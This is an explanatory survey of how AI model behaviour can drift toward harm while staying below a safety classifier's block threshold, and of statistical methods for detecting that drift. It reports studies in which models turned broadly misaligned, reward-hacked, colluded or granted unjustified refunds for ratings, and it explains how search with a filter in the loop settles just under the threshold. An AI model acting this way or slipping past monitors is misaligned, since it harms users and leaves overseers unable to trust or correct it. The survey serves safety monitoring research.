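# Detecting gradual drift toward harm that stays below a safety classifier's threshold

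## What a pass-or-block threshold cannot show

A safety classifier is a model that gives a text or an action a harm score, usually between 0 and 1. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents place such a classifier between the system and its users as a filter. It blocks or flags any output that scores at or above a chosen threshold and passes the rest. Because the filter judges one output at a time, a model can grow steadily more harmful while nearly every output passes. Researchers look for this drift mainly by grading outputs on a continuous scale, comparing whole distributions of scores, or following trends over time. All three methods need a reference, meaning the earlier data, model version or distribution with which they compare current behavior.

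In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, to decide whether a question about demographic groups calls for recognizing a real difference between them, and to give a short reason. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.) Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.2%, but the median toxicity score of the reasons also rose by 7.1%, from 0.0000381 to 0.0000408. The same team screens prompts with a threshold of 0.5, which is about 12,000 times the higher median. A filter set at that threshold would pass the model's typical reason both before and after fine-tuning.

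The result was different when the team compared the two models' answers prompt by prompt. They selected pairs in which the score had risen by more than 0.01 and had a second language model compare the answers. It judged that the reasoning had become more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test prompts, or 26.8%. In one example, the original model wrongly but harmlessly answered that a Catholic diocese should hire a religious education director on qualifications alone. The fine-tuned model correctly allowed a preference for Catholics, then added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The judge makes mistakes, and people who checked a sample of its positive judgments agreed with 84.5% of them. A few scores may also have been above 0.5, since the median doesn't rule that out. Even so, a count of blocked outputs would have missed most of these changes.

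### From text to score to verdict

Many classifiers output the probability that a text is unsafe. A language model can also grade the text. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, the judge model assigns a raw weight to each grade from 1 to 5. These weights are converted to probabilities, the grades are rescaled to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is the probability-weighted mean. If the probability is split evenly between the two lowest grades, the score is 0.125. OpenAI's Moderation API, a public classifier service, returns a separate score for each of 13 harm categories plus a yes-or-no flag. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose the thresholds that turn those scores into flags.

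Operators usually set a threshold by how many false positives they will tolerate, so it doesn't mark the point where harm begins. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items in a test set. At that limit, its own classifier catches 78.6% of harmful requests, while a DeepSeek model with nearly the same F1 score (a common summary of accuracy) catches 46.6%. As *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) notes, a pass shows that an output agrees with the filter, not that it is safe. The gap can be large in practice. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited Bluesky's default moderation, which combines automation and human review. In a random sample, it had labeled only 22.2% of the posts that the auditors considered harmful.

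The verdict also discards most of what the classifier computed. Outputs that score 0.02 and 0.49 both pass at a threshold of 0.5, so the block log would not show typical scores rising from one to the other over a month. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can affect a measured change. A judge graded answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below a threshold counted as misaligned. With the threshold at 20, a training method appeared to lower the misalignment rate by 1.6 percentage points. When the threshold was raised to 40 using the same grades, the reduction was 6.7 points, because most of the change was in borderline answers graded between 20 and 40. A threshold of 20 could understate a deterioration in that range just as easily.

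A filter can keep slightly more of this information. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) rescores a response after each token (a word or piece of a word) and stops it after one very high score or two moderately high scores in a row. This helps with responses that turn harmful partway through. But the rule uses at most two consecutive scores, and detecting change over weeks requires a much longer record.

### Sub-threshold drift and its four shapes

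Sub-threshold drift is a sustained change in behavior, away from the reference and toward harm, during which almost all outputs have a score $s$ below the threshold $\tau$. A single bad answer doesn't qualify, since the change has to last. The definition does not require scores to rise, because in some cases they barely do even as behavior becomes more harmful.

The simplest change in scores is a sudden step. In the notation of *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), scores follow one distribution $F_0$ up to an unknown time $\kappa$ and another, $F_1$, from then on. A model update can cause such a step.

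In a slow ramp, each period is a little worse than the last. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement. Toxicity trended upward in 76% of runs with GPT-4 and 85% of runs with Llama-3.1-405B, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. The measure covers only the direction of the trend, so some of these tweets may have crossed a filter's threshold.

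Sudden and gradual changes are hard to tell apart with few measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. Two measurements are not enough to determine whether that change was sudden or gradual.

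A change can also introduce a constant low rate of bad items. Most outputs still come from the original distribution $F_0$, but a small share $\varepsilon$, the mixing rate, comes from a worse distribution $F_1$, so the stream follows $(1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon F_1$. For example, Kaplan reports a finding by Dickson that nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% for the same models without the fine-tuning. After such a change, the outputs need not get any worse from day to day. A monitor that starts after the change will therefore use the contaminated stream as its baseline.

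Finally, a sequence of harmless steps can be harmful as a whole. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines this condition: the session violates a policy and every turn scores below the turn threshold, but a score that takes the history into account would cross its own threshold. A user might split a prohibited procedure into narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer. Averaging the turn scores may not help, since no turn has to look worse than ordinary traffic.

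Memory can also produce this result. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of simulated discussions among AI agents that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was instructed to be hostile or constructive. The other agents worked from a running summary. Summaries of the hostile discussions scored below 0.5 on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, because they used phrases like "the discussion has become heated". Agents that read them still wrote more toxic replies than agents in the matched constructive runs. The team calls this difference the sub-threshold propagation gap and computes it only over summaries that a filter would pass.

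### Model, requests or classifier

A rising score doesn't show what has changed. The obvious possibility is the model itself. Kaplan notes that providers update models without renaming them and that businesses fine-tune them for special tasks. Xie points out that in a deployed system, the change could also be in the documents it retrieves, its tools or its refusal policy.

The users may have changed rather than the model. More harmful requests can draw more harmful answers from an unchanged model, and they can raise the scores of identical answers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had classifiers rate only the response. One classifier, LLaDA-Guard, gave "unsafe" a probability that was 0.099 higher on average when the prompt was unsafe.

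The classifier may also have become unreliable because its inputs changed. Some classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which another model converts a text. If that model changes, the embeddings shift while the classifier stays the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates such shifts and counts "silent failures", wrong verdicts that the classifier gives with more than 80% confidence. Operators have little chance of noticing these failures by themselves. Leong (2026) writes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% sends no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, which rarely arrive in real time in production.

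Two controls distinguish most of these cases. Giving the model the same prompts at every check keeps changes in what users ask from affecting the comparison. *A Few Steps Further* uses a fixed set of 1,000 prompts. Rescoring a stored set of old outputs tests the classifier, because any change in those scores must come from the scoring.

### How to judge a detector

The false alarm rate is how often a detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. It means little without a unit. A rate of 1% per check gives about one false alarm every two years if the check runs weekly, and about 14 a day if it runs every minute.

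A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and the smallest change a test would detect with that probability is its minimum detectable drift. If a report of "no change" omits the minimum detectable drift, readers can't tell whether there was little drift or the test was too weak to detect it.

Time matters more for a monitor that runs continuously. Detection delay is the number of observations between the start of a change and the alarm. Average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm, and it should be long when nothing has changed and short once something has. These two goals conflict because a higher alarm limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

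### Seven outputs against 1,190

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold lies 4 standard deviations above the mean. The classifier then flags about 3 outputs in 100,000. If the mean rises by 1 standard deviation, the threshold is only 3 standard deviations away, and the classifier flags about 135 in 100,000.

The flag rate rises 43-fold, to 0.00135 per output, but flags are still rare. The chance of at least one flag in $n$ outputs is $1-(1-0.00135)^n$, which reaches 80% at about 1,190 outputs.

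A test on the mean uses every score. Average $n$ scores, and chance variation in the average shrinks to $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. A one-sided 5% test alarms when the average exceeds the old mean by more than $1.645/\sqrt{n}$. For 80% power against a rise of $\delta$ standard deviations, $n$ must be at least $(1.645+0.842)^2/\delta^2$, or $6.18/\delta^2$. With $\delta = 1$ that means 7 outputs. (Six give 79% power, seven give 84%.)

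The same calculation for other rises:

| Rise in the mean, in standard deviations | Outputs for an 80% chance of a flag | Chance of a flag in that many unchanged outputs | Outputs for 80% power with a test on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18,200 | 44% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 6,920 | 20% | 25 |
| 1 | 1,190 | 3.7% | 7 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.2% | 2 |

The flag is even worse at detecting small rises than the output counts suggest. With a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, a first flag is weak evidence of drift, since an unchanged model would produce one 44% of the time.

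The comparison of 7 with 1,190 overstates the mean test's advantage in continuous use. Both methods have a similar false alarm rate for a single check (5% and 3.7%), but an operator who tests every batch of seven gets a false alarm about once in 140 outputs, while the filter gives one about once in 31,600. To match the filter, the operator can average batches of 16 and set a much stricter limit. The mean test then takes about 21 outputs on average to detect the change, against 741 for the filter. This is probably the fairer comparison for continuous use, and it still favors the mean test by a factor of 35.

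The advantage of testing the mean also depends on the shape of the change, and the filter detects harm sooner when it is rare and scores just below the threshold. Suppose 99% of outputs stay as they were and 1% come from a distribution centered 3 standard deviations higher, just below the threshold. The overall mean rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, so a test on the mean needs roughly 7,000 outputs to detect the change, while the filter has an 80% chance of flagging at least one output within about 1,000.

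### Assumptions behind the example

The arithmetic treats outputs as independent. Real outputs come in conversations, where users react to the model's earlier answers and the model builds on them, so seven outputs from one conversation may carry little more information than one. Test questions have the same problem. Kaplan asks each of 30 questions in six wordings and counts the result as 30 independent units, not 180.

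A normal distribution fits toxicity scores badly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), most outputs of GPT-2, an early language model, scored near zero, but the distribution had a long tail, with 4.2% of outputs above 0.5. Scores also bunch at the top of the range. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes quite different toxic texts that all score just under 1 on Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and within 0.003 of one another. Averages over thousands of such scores are almost normally distributed, but averages over seven are not, because one high score can dominate them.

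The example also assumes the old mean and spread are known. If the old mean is estimated from a sample, that sample adds noise too, and the test needs 13 outputs from each period instead of 7. The reference data also has to resemble the traffic the monitor will later process. False alarms in one of Leong's monitors rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic until it was recalibrated.

The assumption most likely to mislead is that the score tracks harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model complied with more harmful requests after each round of fine-tuning, while the mean toxicity of its answers hardly changed. A polite answer to a dangerous question can be harmful without being toxic. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tried to sort texts by suicide risk using OpenAI's self-harm scores and found no fixed cutoff that cleanly separates neighboring levels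 of severity.

Classifier scores can also overstate a rise in harmful answers. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions and then gave it harmful requests in Korean. The share of answers that a safety classifier flagged rose from 5.2% before fine-tuning to 17.9% after. Three native speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. Each found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the one the classifier measured. The share of flagged answers to harmless Korean prompts also rose by 5.5 percentage points, so the classifier was probably reacting in part to a change in how the model wrote.

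## How fine-tuning, search and long runs move behavior without tripping a filter

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham's model gave more harmful answers in Korean after fine-tuning on only harmless instructions. Fine-tuning can have side effects like this because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights. Behavior can also shift while the weights stay fixed. A search procedure can keep picking outputs that happen to be more harmful, and during a long run the model's earlier actions become part of its input.

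### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety training, as Kaplan recounts. The effect can be modest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a later measurement by Rim and colleagues, in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models.

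It isn't obvious why lessons in mathematics should affect refusals at all. Safety seems to depend on a small part of a model: Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite evidence that removing 3% of the weights, if they are the right ones, makes it collapse. A random step among billions of parameters would almost entirely miss the few directions that matter. But training steps aren't random. The first one may run at right angles to the sensitive directions, yet the surface that training descends is curved, and the curvature can bend later steps toward them. Under the conditions Springer and colleagues assume, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time $t$, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. The damage therefore grows at least as fast as

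$$\lambda\gamma^2 t^4,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how sharply safety falls off along those directions and $\gamma$ how strongly the curvature pushes training into them.

If the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, it reaches only one sixteenth of its final size halfway through the run. A test that detects only losses above a tenth of the final one would find nothing until 56% of the run had passed, since $0.56^4 \approx 0.1$, so a smooth decline can look like a sudden failure. The proof covers only early training and assumes that the starting model is already optimal on safety, so the curve may not hold over a long run.

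*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the damage from fine-tuning in the network's late layers. The model still represents that a request is dangerous, but those layers no longer reliably turn that information into a refusal. The usual explanation was that a few training examples work directly against safety. According to the paper, such examples are sufficient to cause the collapse but not necessary, so screening them out of a fine-tuning set doesn't guarantee a safe result.

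### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misaligned on unrelated ones. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions the team had picked for showing interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

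According to Kaplan, the same insecure code had little effect when the training data presented it as teaching material. That suggests the model generalizes from what the data imply about the writer's intent, and not just from the code. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) before and after narrow fine-tuning. Activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar where the activations had overlapped before fine-tuning. If a model represents two topics in overlapping ways, training on one will also shift how it represents the other.

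Harmful and harmless training may also push a model in much the same direction. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far activations moved along directions associated with traits such as harmlessness. In Llama and Gemma models, harmless math exercises and bad medical advice shifted these measurements in nearly the same direction, but the medical advice shifted them farther. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in behavior when they trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted reply. Both sets produced some broad misalignment, and the downvoted replies produced more.

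Fine-tuning on insecure code has a weak effect on most open models. Dickson's 0.68% average across nine of them is typical of the low end. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a twin trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their twins in both training runs. The team also reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark.

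Other training topics affect small models much more than insecure code does. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code, and 29.2% after training on subtly wrong professional advice. The proportion of harmful data matters too. With its reasoning switched off, one of Kaplan's models shifted steadily as the share of harmful medical advice in its training set grew.

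These studies score misalignment with a language-model judge rather than a deployed filter, which would probably block some of the cruder answers. But at a misalignment rate of 0.68%, more than 99% of outputs would still pass even if the filter caught every misaligned one. Many misaligned outputs also wouldn't look harmful. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned 8 open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately. They judged four of these (hallucination, flattery, deception and discrimination) against a known fact or correct answer. A filter that reads only the output usually has no such answer to compare it with, so it will pass a politely worded false statement. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in which behaviors had changed. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly shifted.

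### Gradual or abrupt during training

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training runs of about 40 steps. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93.3% of the coding task. Across the seven affected runs, the last clean checkpoint fell between steps 8 and 36. A checkpoint counted as clean if it showed no statistically significant difference from the twin trained on secure code, so a small earlier rise could have escaped notice.

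Zhang and colleagues plotted misalignment against training loss (the model's error on its training data) instead of training steps. In most cases, misalignment rose smoothly, roughly logarithmically, as the loss fell. This could explain part of the difference between the two findings. In some of Zhang's runs, the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, so a change that was smooth in loss would look abrupt when plotted against steps. It doesn't explain why the DeepSeek model deteriorated after it had nearly finished learning its task.

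*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible sharp transition in the model's internal state as misalignment set in, contrary to what some researchers have proposed. Internal readings went up and down throughout training, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. The misalignment was sensitive to minor surface features of the training data. A few aligned examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but when those surface features were evened out, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

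Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch, who estimated that alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change in behavior during such fine-tuning, and that it deteriorates last, after style and persona. This makes detection harder, because a detector that responds to any change will respond mostly to style.

### Picking the best of many outputs

In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ candidate answers, a reward model scores them for quality, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model, but if reward and harm are even weakly positively correlated, the selected answers will be more harmful on average than the model's typical answers.

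Suppose both follow normal distributions, measured in standard deviations from their means, with correlation $\rho$. A candidate with reward $r$ then has an expected harm of $\rho r$. Let $e_n$ be the expected reward of the best of $n$ candidates. The expected harm of the pick is

$$\rho\, e_n.$$

For 100 candidates, $e_n$ is 2.51, so a correlation of 0.3 raises mean harm by 0.75 standard deviations. If the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the original mean, as in the earlier example, the classifier still flags only about 37 picks in 100,000.

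| Candidates per answer | Mean reward of the pick (standard deviations) | Rise in mean harm (standard deviations) | Picks flagged per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 81 |

With 100 candidates, an operator would need about 4,300 outputs for an 80% chance of seeing one flag. A test of the mean at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting the shift after 11 outputs. The first ten candidates produce more than half of the shift that 100 produce.

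The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the actual correlation can be negative. For example, a reward model that penalizes harm makes selection safer. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search over the software around a coding agent (its prompts, tools and checks) and found that better versions were often both more functional and more secure. But searching for functionality alone improved security only marginally.

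The correlation may also change among extreme candidates, so a correlation measured on typical outputs is an unreliable guide to the outputs a search will pick. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on grade-school math problems rose and then fell as $n$ grew. With more candidates, the search finds more unusual answers that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for true quality as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

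### Repeated search with a filter in the loop

An iterated search uses each round's winner as the starting point for the next, so small shifts can add up. An evolutionary search does this with a population, copying successful members with small changes and dropping the rest. If each winner's variants scatter around it as widely as the original candidates did, harm in the example rises by 0.75 standard deviations per round, or 3 over four rounds.

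When the filter is inside the loop, it deletes every candidate at or above the threshold before the reward model picks one. At first it deletes almost nothing, and mean harm climbs as before. Once the candidates fall on both sides of the threshold, the filter removes the most harmful part of each batch, while the reward model still tends to pick the more harmful of those that remain. In the example, these two effects cancel when the average pick is a little less than one standard deviation below the threshold. The selected outputs gather there because that region has the highest reward of those the filter allows.

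From then on the filter deletes roughly a quarter of all candidates, but every output that leaves the loop passes. An operator who logs only the final outputs will see no blocks. The number of rejections inside the loop is much more informative, because it started close to zero.

Errors in the classifier make this worse. Two candidates may get the same harm score even though one is more harmful. If reward rises with actual harm, the search tends to pick the more harmful one, so the outputs it selects just below the threshold can be more harmful than ordinary outputs with the same score.

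### Experiments on selection and self-improvement

The clearest demonstration concerns accuracy rather than harm. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their instructions, into a simulated market for arithmetic answers. Each agent earned a fixed fee per answer and paid for every token it wrote. New agents with slightly rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. Over 25 rounds, average answer length fell from 309 to 160 tokens, as expected, but accuracy also fell from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell because the market favored shorter answers and longer answers were more accurate (a correlation of 0.82 across agents), even though nothing in the market penalized accuracy itself.

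No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so strategy can't explain the result. Random rewriting of the instructions can't explain it either, because accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in a control market with no selection, though that change wasn't statistically significant.

El and Zou (2025) measured harm directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages and news posts. A simulated audience of 20 picked the text it preferred from each pair, and El and Zou fine-tuned each model on its winning texts. Harmful behavior rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the models before fine-tuning. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Disinformation in the same model's news posts rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, but it fell in the other model's posts. Because the comparison is with models that had not been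 fine-tuned, some of the rise could come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's choices.

Choosing between two candidates is weak selection, and most of the absolute rates stayed low. Kaplan describes a stronger case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model learned to cheat to earn reward on coding tasks and became misaligned well beyond those tasks. Safety training on chat prompts then made its chat answers look aligned, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

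In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several systems that improve themselves. One searched for 20 rounds for a better way to organize a coding agent's work, optimizing only for performance. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning design looked innocuous. It wrote three solutions and combined them into a final answer, which is best-of-n selection with $n = 3$. The researchers found that the combining step favored more detailed solutions, and for malicious requests those were the more dangerous ones.

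Evidence about drift over many generations is thin. El and Zou trained for a single round, and the workflow experiment compares only the beginning and the end. Shao and colleagues followed one kind of self-training in detail, in which two models with 7 billion parameters invented coding problems and trained on solving them for 200 steps. A safety test every 10 steps showed a gradual decline. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks a drift index over cycles of self-improvement, but on only three types of benchmark task. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a 1% loss of safety per generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$), but the figure is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured a steady 1% loss over 50 generations.

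### How a long run changes its own input

A language model's next output depends on everything in its context, including the instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and any notes retrieved from memory. In a long run, the model has written much of this context itself. An unusual action therefore makes similar actions more likely later, especially if the context shows that it succeeded.

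Even a record of entirely harmless work can have this effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents complete benign tasks, save short lessons from them and retrieve the most relevant ones later. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks that agents carried out before and after they built up a memory. In the last column, extra instructions of the same length replace the memories.

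| Model | Before | With memories | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So the content of the memories is responsible, not the longer prompt. The lessons describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop, which makes the agent more likely to act. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents even less safe. Part of the increase in unsafe behavior comes from greater competence. In up to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model and the test, the agent had failed the task without memory because its output was incorrectly formatted, and the memory mainly helped it get the format right.

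When agents added memories as they worked, harmful behavior rose sharply and then leveled off. In runs longer than 800 steps, it kept getting worse. Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced harmful behavior but also made the agents refuse more harmless tasks.

Rewards in a model's context can weaken a trained habit within a few rounds. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model to use a coding tool on math problems, then showed it easy problems on which working without the tool earned a higher reward. After five such rounds, its accuracy on hard problems had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%, and its use of the tool on them had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, a change that no filter would flag.

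Agents drift toward behavior that is rewarded. In a second experiment, eight agents decided each round whether to collude, and collusion was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. Despite training against it, collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed.

A single event can also change an agent's behavior. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. In the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. Each test used only ten questions, so the safety measurements are coarse, but the highly rated refund is a plausible cause.

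### Permitted steps with a harmful result

Harmless steps can add up to harm even when no user has split up a request. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that built a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Building and running such a tool are each fine, so a filter that scored each action separately could detect the problem only by checking what the data contained and what the tool left in.

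The same team gave eight models pairs of related tasks, a harmless one in which the agent might build a tool and a riskier one in which it might reuse that tool. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. In 20% to 40% of the 25 test cases, depending on the model, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, typically because it left out a check. The harm then comes from a missing step, which produces no output for a filter to score.

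### Which cause produces which shape

Fine-tuning appears as a sudden step in live traffic, even if misalignment grew gradually during training, because users see only the finished model. Most answers are unaffected, so the step often consists of a small share of misaligned answers mixed in with normal ones. Best-of-n selection also produces a step, on the day an operator turns it on. Repeated search shifts behavior gradually, and the shift levels off below the threshold if the filter is part of the search loop.

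Long runs are less predictable. In Zhao's shorter runs, harmful behavior rose quickly and then leveled off, while the refund agent's behavior changed all at once.

| Cause | Likely shape on live traffic | What limits a count of blocked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Sudden step, often with a low mixing rate | Few answers change, and many of those look harmless |
| Best-of-n selection | Sudden step | The mean rises, but few outputs reach the threshold |
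| Repeated search | Slow ramp, then a plateau if a filter is in the loop | The search discards the outputs that would be blocked |
| Memory and rewarded history | Fast rise and plateau, or a jump after one event | Each action resembles earlier, successful ones |
| Combined actions | A sequence of harmless steps | No single score has to rise |

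## Grading outputs instead of passing or blocking them

Fine-tuning, search and long runs can make a model's outputs more harmful even when few of them reach the classifier's threshold. To measure this drift, an operator needs a continuous proxy, a graded quantity that stands in for harmfulness. The operator can compute four such proxies from outputs alone.

| Proxy | What it requires | What it costs |
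|---|---|---|
| A classifier's raw score | A classifier that returns its probability and not just its verdict | One short pass per output, cheap enough for all traffic |
| A judge model's rating | A second language model and a written rubric | A full model call per output, so usually only a sample |
| The refusal rate on fixed questions | Permission to query the model, and a way to tell refusing from complying | A few dozen to a few hundred queries per check |
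| The score difference between two versions | The old version, or its stored answers to the same prompts | Two sets of answers, both scored |

### Scores, ratings and refusals

The classifier already computes a raw score to reach its verdict, so using that score adds almost no expense. OpenAI offers its Moderation API for free. Scores below the usual cutoff are also informative. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that the open classifiers ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 did best with a threshold near 0.1 instead of the customary 0.5, so a good share of the texts they scored between 0.1 and 0.5 were harmful.

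Very small scores are easier to compare as logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the ends of the scale. In an average of the raw probabilities, one output at 0.9 outweighs 20,000 outputs at 0.00004. On the logit scale, the 7.1% rise in median toxicity that Pan and colleagues measured is a step of 0.07, the same as a rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.517. But logits also magnify meaningless variation among harmless texts.

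A slower classifier doesn't necessarily give a better grade. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a classifier that scores a response in a single pass, taking 68 milliseconds, with one that first writes about 238 tokens of reasoning and takes about 10 seconds. Scoring a million outputs one at a time would take 19 hours with the first and 117 days with the second. The reasoning classifier also put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, probably because it had already reached a verdict in its reasoning before giving the score. Such scores are hardly better than pass or block for measuring drift. However, the comparison covers only one reasoning classifier.

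Judge ratings cost more than classifier scores, but a rubric can cover things that no toxicity classifier measures, such as whether a model asks for more access than its task requires. Operators can use a judge's token probabilities to turn its grades into a smooth score, but some providers hide those probabilities, leaving only the number the judge writes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, in six open language models that were flagging harmful content. Stated confidence matched the models' actual accuracy more closely, while token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

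An outside auditor can measure refusal rates on a closed model because doing so requires only text access. Each answer is counted as a refusal or not, but the rate over a fixed set of questions is graded. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Automatic refuse-or-comply labels matched reviewers' labels on 71 of 72 replies, but with so few requests, the refusal rate had to move by 11 to 23 percentage points before the test would reliably detect the change.

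### DART: the same prompt, before and after

In their DART audit, Pan and colleagues compared the scores of two versions and sent a pair of answers to the judge when the score rose by more than 0.01. The judge confirmed 435 pairs (26.8% of the test set) and rated 283 of them severe.

The team chose this small cutoff, 0.01, using 400 other pairs that people had labeled. That cutoff had the highest F1 score, which balances precision (the share of flagged pairs that really were worse) and recall (the share of worse pairs that were flagged).

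| Cutoff for the rise in score | Precision | Recall | Test pairs confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 58% | 91% | 518 |
| 0.01 | 72% | 81% | 435 |
| 0.02 | 81% | 68% | 307 |
| 0.03 | 86% | 54% | 214 |
| 0.05 | 91% | 37% | 126 |

Even a cutoff of 0.05, a tenth of a typical filter threshold, would miss nearly two thirds of the cases.

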